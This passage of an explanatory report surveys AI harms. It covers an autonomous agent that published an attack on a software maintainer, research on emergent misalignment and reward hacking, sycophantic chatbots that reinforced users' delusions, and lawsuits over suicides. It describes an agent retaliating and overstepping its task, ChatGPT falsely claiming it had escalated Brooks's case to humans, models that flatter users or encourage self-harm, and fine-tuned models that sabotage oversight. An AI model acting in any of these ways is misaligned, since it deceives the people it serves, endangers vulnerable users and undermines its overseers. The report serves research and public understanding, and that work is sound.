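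The agent soon published an apology but left the attack online. In the apology, quoted by DeepakNess, it promised to do better at reading a project's policies before contributing.

On 13 February the news site Ars Technica published an article about the affair that included quotations Shambaugh had never written. Benj Edwards, who co-wrote it, said that he had been ill and in a hurry, and had accidentally presented ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog as a direct quotation, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh, whose blog blocks AI programs, suspects that ChatGPT could not open the page and made up plausible sentences instead. Ars Technica withdrew the article, and its editor-in-chief apologised two days later in *Editor’s Note* (2026). Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reported that the site later dismissed Edwards.

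### What the operator disclosed

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had set up accounts for the agent, switched between models from several companies, and told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it went online. After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it "you should act more professional".

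They also shared the agent's persona file. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that at the start of every session, OpenClaw agents read a file called SOUL.md, which describes their personality, values and style. This agent's file began by describing it as important and "a scientific programming God!" The file also contained the lines "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down", and a section headed "The Only Real Rule" that read, "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

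The file did not instruct the agent to harm anyone, and its one real rule arguably forbade what the agent did. But that rule was only text in the agent's context, as were several lines that encouraged confrontation. Shambaugh points out on his blog, The Shamblog, that the file contains none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

### How autonomous the attack was

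Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

The agent's activity on the software platform GitHub supports the first explanation. It worked at regular intervals for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, according to The Shamblog. The research and the long posts also appeared too quickly for a person to have produced them. This is good evidence that a program wrote the text, but it doesn't rule out a short message from the operator telling it to retaliate. The only activity logs come from GitHub, and an anonymous operator has an obvious reason to play down their own part. Willison thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but noted that it would be trivial to prompt one to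 do it.

If the operator's account is true, the agent chose to attack Shambaugh, but the operator still bears much of the responsibility, because they gave the agent a place to publish, told it to respond without asking and decided not to review what it published. Responsibility for the persona file is harder to assign, because the agent could edit it. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added, and Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some lines and the agent added others.

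A similar case suggests that this was not an isolated incident. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about Wikipedia's editors after they banned it from contributing.

### Emergent misalignment

An operator can delete an instruction from a prompt or persona file, but training changes the model itself, and the effects can spread far beyond what the developers meant to teach. In April 2025, for example, an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

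The best-studied example comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They took models that had already gone through post-training and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a small, specialised set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the request had not asked for. Afterwards, the models praised dictators and recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

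Betley and colleagues had another model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how free it was of harmful intent) and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, by this standard, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Some of the questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, invite grandiose answers, so neither figure predicts how often such a model would turn hostile in ordinary use.

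Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Models fine-tuned on the same flawed code mostly did not either when the requests said that the code was for a security course. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and its apparent purpose mattered.

A calculation like the one for the melodramatic character shows why the user's purpose might matter. Suppose a malicious character is 20 times as likely as a helpful one to provide flawed code without a warning. One example of such an answer then multiplies the odds that the character is malicious by 20. If the user has asked for flawed code to teach a class, both characters would provide it, and the odds hardly change. Fine-tuning could favour the malicious character for the same reason, although it does not literally multiply odds. That character would also answer questions about money or politics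 differently.

### Later experiments

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and found that it extends well beyond code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set caused more misalignment than the flawed code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are also harder for developers to spot in training data.

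The misalignment also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without giving it any examples of bad ones. A version of o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

Small models can also become misaligned. Edward Turner and colleagues, whose work the OpenAI study summarises, got a model with 14 billion parameters to give misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

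Mixing in harmless data sometimes helps, but bad examples can still do harm when good ones outnumber them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models fine-tuned on equal parts harmful advice and ordinary chats. Only one became clearly misaligned, on about 18% of answers. In the OpenAI study, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when a quarter of the health advice was wrong. For code, the share of bad examples had to reach three quarters.

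In all these experiments, researchers deliberately created the bad data or rewards. A more realistic risk is reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading. In the OpenAI study, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but none of their answers counted as misaligned on the main test. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites other work in which reward hacking did lead to general misalignment.

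### Why narrow training spreads

OpenAI's researchers think that models learn many personas from their original training text, including malicious ones. They think fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious persona because that persona makes the bad answers more probable, and the model then also shows the persona's other behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found support for this in four models that anyone can download. They identified internal features that fine-tuning had strengthened, then searched a million web documents for text linked to those features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination.

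Nadaf looked for such a persona in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The model's activations differed between the two cases in a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

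That is strong causal evidence, but only for one model. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the result of the original comparison in the model's answers. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on flawed code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after fine-tuning on the educational version.

Research summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) suggests a rival explanation, which is that becoming harmful in general is a more stable way for a model to fit the bad training examples than learning to be harmful on only one subject.

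Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of an evil persona. They measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another, but Nadaf found that separately fine-tuned versions of the Qwen model shared nearly the same direction. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open, partly because differences between the experiments make it hard to test the explanations against each other.

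### Finding and steering traits inside a model

Developers can make use of these internal patterns without settling why they arise. One tool is the persona vector, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Starting from a written description of a trait, such as malice, a program gets the model to produce some answers that show the trait and others that do not. The vector v is the average activations with the trait minus the average without it, much as for the assistant axis. Developers can then monitor how strongly the model's activations point along v, or change them directly:

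h ← h + αv

Here h is a layer's activations and α sets the strength of the change. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it, and neither requires retraining.

Finding a persona vector requires naming the trait in advance. OpenAI's researchers instead looked for what harmful fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large number of features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after the fine-tuning and tested the effect of strengthening each one. Ten had a marked effect on misalignment. The one with the largest effect, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

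The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers in the ordinary test. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and a developer checking a new model may not.

Steering a model too strongly makes it incoherent, so Wang and colleagues at OpenAI limited the steering so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Nadaf's method of blocking the persona during fine-tuning also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. That would be a problem for, say, a security firm that wants a model to write flawed code for its tests. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* cites a comparison of several training methods, none of which fully preserved the narrow behaviour while preventing the broad misalignment.

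Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code cut the misalignment of a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on flawed code to 0.1%, and retraining on a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after further training. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

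## Chatbots that confirm a user's delusions

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Chatbots can reinforce delusions through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is misleading or against the user's interests. Training can strengthen this tendency, as it did in the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

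### How training rewards agreement

An answer's score in post-training usually combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. People often like answers that agree with them, so giving more weight to their approval can train a chatbot to agree with users more.

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, then

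total score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

With w = 0.1, the honest answer scores higher than the flattering one, 0.77 to 0.63. With w = 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes flattery more likely.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar shift. The update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

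OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was a poor way to catch the problem because it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. The release finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

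OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not compare models trained with and without the thumbs-up signal, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed to the problem. The problem also began before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that the company's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe.

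### How a false belief builds on itself

A user can easily mistake repeated agreement for growing evidence. If ten independent experts approve an idea, and each would be twice as likely to approve it if it were right as if it were wrong, their approval raises the odds that it is right about a thousandfold. Ten approvals from a chatbot that would approve the idea whether or not it was right should not raise those odds at all.

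Each approval also stays in the context, where it makes further approval more likely, and memory can carry it into new conversations. OpenAI saw memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happens broadly.

A chatbot can also invent details that seem to confirm the belief. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises a BBC investigation into Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland. After his cat died, he spent hours a day talking to Ani, a character in xAI's Grok. Ani reportedly told him that xAI employees were monitoring them and named real people connected to the company, which he took as proof. It then allegedly said that people were coming to kill him. He went outside at 3 a.m. with a hammer and a knife, but nobody was there.

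Researchers at Stanford studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and more than 45% of all messages, including the users' own, showed signs of delusion. The chatbots often rephrased and extended what the user had said and added that it had grand implications.

A second Stanford analysis, also summarised by Brinsa, modelled how users and chatbots influenced each other. People tended to introduce delusional ideas in short bursts, and chatbots kept them going for much longer. The strongest influence in the model was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Lu and colleagues found instead that the user's latest message matters most, but they studied persona in shorter, simulated conversations.

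### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old business owner and father in Toronto, had no history of mental illness. In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). The transcripts run to more than a million words, longer than all seven Harry Potter books together.

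Brooks began with thought experiments, but the supposed discovery grew to include critical weaknesses in the internet, which ChatGPT urged him to report to the US National Security Agency and other authorities. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield. He came to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self showed he could not die. He repeatedly asked whether any of this was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times, according to a summary that Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues wrote for a psychiatry podcast.

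The episode took about 300 hours of conversation over about three weeks. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Brooks escaped it with help from Gemini. Gemini may have helped because its context did not contain weeks of agreement.

Adler ran ChatGPT's messages to Brooks through classifiers (programs that label text) that OpenAI had developed with MIT and made public. They labelled more than 85% of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming Brooks's uniqueness, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. It is hard to know how unusual these shares are without the same figures for ordinary conversations. Still, a company could have used such labels to flag the conversation for a person to read.

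When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked whether this was true, it said his expressions of distress had automatically set off a critical alert and that it had set off another manually. A few hours later it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". ChatGPT could not request a review or see whether any automatic alert existed. OpenAI had not added such a feature, but ChatGPT's answers were so insistent that Adler, who knew the system, asked the company whether it had.

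Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. After an automated exchange, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the information it remembered about him. When he asked for his case to go to the safety or legal team, he received general advice about hallucination. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, but again got no specific answer.

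Adler recommends that companies train support staff for such reports, give chatbots an accurate list of their own features, and nudge users to start new conversations. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version and that the company had since improved responses to people in distress, partly by encouraging breaks during long sessions.

### Spiralism

Brooks's supposed discovery was his own, but many other users came to share similar mystical beliefs after talking with chatbots. Adele Lopez described this pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* in September 2025 and called it spiralism. According to Brinsa, these users reported contact with "the Spiral", a mystical force connected with consciousness, hidden physics and rights for AI. Lopez wrote that the chatbots also recruited users to spread the message. Some users set up websites or newsletters, or built custom chatbots to sustain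 the beliefs.

Loupia (2026) reports in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* that Lopez counted about 10,000 cases in 2025 on Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X. The count covers public posts and includes no diagnoses. Some of the posts may be role-play, and the count misses people who kept their beliefs private. Many of the accounts drew little or no response, and some of their posts seemed aimed more at the training data of future models than at human readers.

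Lopez thinks most of these users take spiralism at least somewhat seriously and feel hopeful and energised by it. She considered writing that most cases were harmless but could not honestly say so. She also doubts that psychosis is the right category for what she saw.

The similarity between strangers' beliefs is evidence that the chatbots supplied some of the ideas. Many people were using the same few models, which are likely to continue similar conversations in similar ways. But users could also have copied ideas and prompts from one another's posts.

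### Tests of how often models reinforce delusions

The first tests of whether chatbots confirm delusions used invented users. For *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues wrote 16 conversations of 12 turns each. In each one, the user has a delusion, such as believing they are a messiah, that gradually leads towards a related harm, such as financial ruin. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) note in *DelusionEval* that many models confirmed the delusions.

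Researchers in New York and London later posed as a user with symptoms of schizophrenia-spectrum psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more restrained, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. All the test items came from a single invented conversation, so the ranking might change with another user.

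Other researchers have tried to make simulated users more varied or realistic. *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis* describes how an MIT team generated more than 2,000 scenarios from 18 reported cases. *AI Psychosis* (2026) based its simulated users on real people's Reddit posts.

Moore and colleagues used real conversations instead. They took 589 excerpts, mostly of about 20 messages, from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. At each user message, they gave the model under test the original conversation up to that point, without the model's own earlier replies, and asked for one reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored each reply from 0 to 10 for a given behaviour, and replies above a cut-off counted as showing it.

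| Model | Endorsed the delusion | Claimed grand significance | Misrepresented its sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.5% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 22.3% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 23.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4% | 24.5% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 33.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 54.5% | 56.3% |
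| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 49.1% | 66.2% |
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.8% | 81.1% |

OpenAI's models got worse from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, then improved sharply with GPT-5.4. Larger models were not reliably better, and in the Qwen pair the larger one endorsed delusions twice as often. The smaller Qwen model was still not safe despite its low scores, because it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5% of the relevant replies.

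GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion outright, but 41% of its replies in the relevant excerpts contained mystical or metaphysical themes. Letting models reason before they answered made little difference. In its written reasoning, one Qwen model often justified its replies by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. In one case it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that the user's love made it alive within the story.

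Chatbots behaved worse in longer conversations. With 100 more earlier messages in the context, a chatbot's delusional behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points and its expressions of attachment to the user by about 6, even after the researchers adjusted for how often it had already behaved that way.

These percentages are not rates for ordinary use. The researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, and having its replies in the context may have led other models to give answers they would seldom give otherwise. The judge matched human labels only about 78% of the time. The test may also understate the danger. GPT-4o did much better in it than the original chatbots, most of which were GPT-4o too. Part of that gap comes from choosing the worst excerpts, but the real products may have had memory or system prompts that the test left out.

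### Whether chatbots cause delusions

The press often calls these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and delusions are one of its main symptoms. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* examines whether chatbots cause psychosis or mostly attract people who already had it. Chatbots could also make an existing illness worse.

The evidence that chatbots can make healthy people psychotic is thin. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes what is probably the first peer-reviewed case report of psychosis linked to chatbot use, published by psychiatrists at the university. The patient had never had psychosis but had several risk factors. Everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, so the lack of earlier episodes doesn't show that she would have stayed well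 without the chatbot. Brooks is a better example of a healthy person who developed delusional beliefs, but he gave them up within weeks after a second opinion. That looks more like being deceived by a trusted source than like a lasting psychotic illness.

There is more support for the idea that chatbots sustain or worsen delusions. In the Stanford logs, chatbots sustained false beliefs that users had introduced. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* compares this to a delusion shared by two people, which often ends only when the two are separated. A user who discusses paranoid ideas only with a chatbot may end up worse off than one who has no chatbot. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues reviewed news reports of 17 cases and found that some people had moved from harmless practical use to a consuming fixation, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). But reporters choose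 dramatic cases, and growing use of a chatbot could also be an early symptom of the illness.

The sceptical explanation is that chatbots provide the theme of a delusion but don't cause it. People with psychosis have long had delusions about radio and television, and on this view some now have them about AI. This would explain many cases, but not easily that of Brooks, who had no previous illness and recovered quickly.

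Health records could help to separate these explanations. If chatbots only change the theme of delusions, the number of new psychosis cases should stay the same while more of them involve AI. If chatbots make healthy people ill, new cases should rise as more people use them. If chatbots mainly worsen existing illness, relapses and hospital stays should increase more than first cases. A small rise in new cases would be hard to detect, however. If a country normally had 25 new cases per 100,000 people a year and chatbots added one, ordinary variation could hide the 4% increase.

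Chat logs matched with medical records could show whether symptoms began before heavy use, whether the delusional idea first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's, and whether the belief faded when the person stopped using the chatbot. A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence. Companies already give different versions of a model to different users before a release, as OpenAI did with the April update, and they could compare signs of delusion between the groups as well as thumbs-up ratings. Such a trial could ethically compare the current version with one designed to be less sycophantic. It would show whether sycophancy contributes to delusions, but not how many people would have become ill without any chatbot.

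The companies own most of the necessary data. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that companies are more likely to publish findings that reflect well on them, so outside researchers would need access to all the results, favorable or not.

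## Deaths and injuries after conversations about suicide

Some people who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts have since died, and several of their families blame the chatbot. They say chatbots supplied dangerous information, agreed that death was reasonable, discouraged users from telling anyone else, or carried on a role-play or friendship without recognising a crisis. Many cases combine several of these failures. Most of the details come from lawsuits, in which lawyers choose the messages that help their clients, so they remain allegations until a court has tested them. In the United States and Canada, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.

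### Chai's Eliza, 2023

The Belgian man who died after talking with the chatbot Eliza for six weeks had been anxious about climate change before he began using it. His widow told his story in March 2023 to the Belgian newspaper *La Libre*, which withheld his name. She said he came to hope that AI would save the planet and offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would look after the Earth.

Eliza encouraged him. When a user presents their own death as a noble act, a chatbot can naturally continue the conversation by agreeing, and sycophancy makes this more likely. The man did not need to ask for dangerous information, so a filter that looks only for such requests could have missed the danger.

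Chai later added a message that points users to sources of help. The widow, who read the conversations, believes her husband would still be alive without them, but his anxiety began before he started using Eliza.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI, 2024

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024, less than a year after he started using Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the app's developer, Character Technologies, that October. She alleged that he became addicted to the app and that his mental health declined significantly, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*.

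He was most attached to a character based on a fantasy series. According to Garcia's complaint, he wrote in their last exchange that he could come home to the character, and it urged him to do so. In the story, this was a reunion between lovers, so the model was very likely to continue with an eager reply. A person who knew he had talked about suicide would have dropped the story and asked what he meant.

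The parties have since agreed to settle, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*. AI Productivity's *California Court Consolidates 12+ ChatGPT Harm and Suicide Lawsuits Against OpenAI* dates the agreement to January 2026. So no jury decided whether the app caused his death, but the case produced an important early ruling on chatbots and product liability.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT, 2025

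Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that he began describing anxiety and numbness to ChatGPT in late autumn, and that it started giving him information about suicide methods in January. They say it gave him more detail in March and again a few hours before his mother found his body. They also allege that ChatGPT recognised a medical emergency in photographs he uploaded after earlier suicide attempts, but continued the conversation.

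In other alleged messages, Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to blame themselves, and ChatGPT replied that he did not owe them survival and offered to draft a suicide note. When he said he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would try to stop him, ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to and suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you".

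His parents attribute these replies to OpenAI's decisions. They say that in May 2024 the company replaced ChatGPT's rule to refuse requests about self-harm with instructions to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". The instructions also prohibited encouraging self-harm, which the parents say was hard to reconcile with staying on the subject. They allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care.

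### Alice Carrier and ChatGPT

Kristie Carrier, a Canadian, sued OpenAI and Altman on 11 June 2026 over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, Alice, in 2025. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), a Reuters report, outlines her claims. Alice, a web developer in Montreal, began using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix problems with computers and gaming consoles. In 2024 she started to ask it about her suicidal thoughts.

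At first ChatGPT told Alice to contact a crisis line or the emergency services. Her mother alleges that after OpenAI made ChatGPT's replies sound more human, the chatbot behaved more like a friend or therapist, criticised Alice's partner and encouraged her to keep chatting. It suggested a crisis line again after Alice said she had attempted suicide. When she replied that crisis lines didn't help, it allegedly agreed.

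A chatbot can therefore discourage someone from seeking help without proposing secrecy. It gives the standard advice, the user rejects it, and the chatbot agrees with the user, as it might with any everyday complaint. Someone who counted only the referrals would record two successes and miss the discouragement that followed.

Carrier alleges that her daughter mentioned suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, and that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation or sent one to a person for review. She wants damages and a court order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm automatically and display warnings. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT Alice used was no longer available.

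### The lawsuits in late 2026

California's courts now handle most of the state lawsuits against OpenAI together, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Lawyers asked for this in November 2025, when there were eight lawsuits. Two concerned minors, and four alleged that OpenAI had violated California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. The number of lawsuits rose to 12 in early 2026 and 18 by June. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December.

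One judge, Ethan Schulman, decides the preliminary questions the cases share, but each family keeps its own claim. In August he appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Some of the 33 lawsuits do not involve a death. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) includes a claim by Allan Brooks, the Toronto man who believed that he had made a mathematical discovery. Two of the lawsuits filed in October come from people who say that ChatGPT made them psychotic and that they are recovering. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes another San Francisco suit, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to kill himself. The rise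 in lawsuits also reflects the work of a few law firms, since two organisations filed most of the early ones.

One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, and then romanticised death. According to the lawsuit, Mathias asked the chatbot in late March whether he should kill himself, and it did not end the conversation or alert anyone.

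In a separate federal case over a murder and suicide, OpenAI asked the court to pause or dismiss the claims because of a similar lawsuit in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, Courthouse News reported in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. His ruling decided only that both cases could continue at the same time.

A North Carolina couple is suing Google, alleging that a version of Gemini on school-issued Chromebooks drew their healthy 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her in planning suicide. According to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, the case has moved to a federal court in California. A school's decision to provide the chatbot could make it harder for Google to argue that the family had accepted the risks, and could raise questions about the school's supervision.

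State governments have also begun to sue OpenAI. Florida sued first, in June 2026, accusing the company of offering guidance on self-harm, giving information to school shooters and addicting young users. Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. California's attorney general sued in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

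The eight October suits mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. A family has to connect the chatbot to one person's death, but a state alleging deception can focus on what the company promised and knew, and may be able to win without proving the cause of any particular death.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI answered the Raine lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said a "full reading of his chat history" showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

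As part of its defense, OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts and other significant risk factors for several years before he used it. This history offers another explanation for his death, but it does not by itself clear the company. A product can harm someone who was already vulnerable, and a bad reply is most dangerous to vulnerable people.

The company also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. His parents describe thousands of chats over a few months, and more than 300 a day by April. In 5,000 chats, 100 referrals would be one in every 50. The count also doesn't show what ChatGPT said after each referral. If it recommended a crisis line and then supplied dangerous information, the referral did little good, and it suggests that the system had detected the danger. His parents argue that OpenAI could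 have stopped these conversations because it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. If he did, others had a chance to help. But the only evidence cited is what a boy in distress told a chatbot, and those people may remember it differently.

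Finally, OpenAI points to its terms of use, which required a parent's consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. This is probably its weakest argument on the facts, if not in law. A company that knows many teenagers use its product can expect some of them to be suicidal, and a contract clause does nothing to protect them. California also generally allows minors to cancel their contracts. Adam's father, Matthew Raine, also argued in *Questions for the Record* (Raine, 2025), his written answers to US senators, that companies should not be able to use fine print to conceal evidence of harm to children.

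### Product or service, design or speech

Many of the lawsuits rely on strict product liability, which makes the maker of a defective product liable for injuries the product causes, even if the maker was careful. This rule normally covers products, not services, and courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", and if the California courts agree, these claims would fail. The families could still argue that OpenAI was negligent, but they would have to show that it had not taken reasonable care.

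Earlier rulings on whether social media platforms are products are mixed. In 2023 a California court dismissed a design claim against Facebook because it saw the platform as closer to a service than a product, according to the National Law Review. The same year, a federal court considered whether each disputed function was a product rather than classifying whole platforms.

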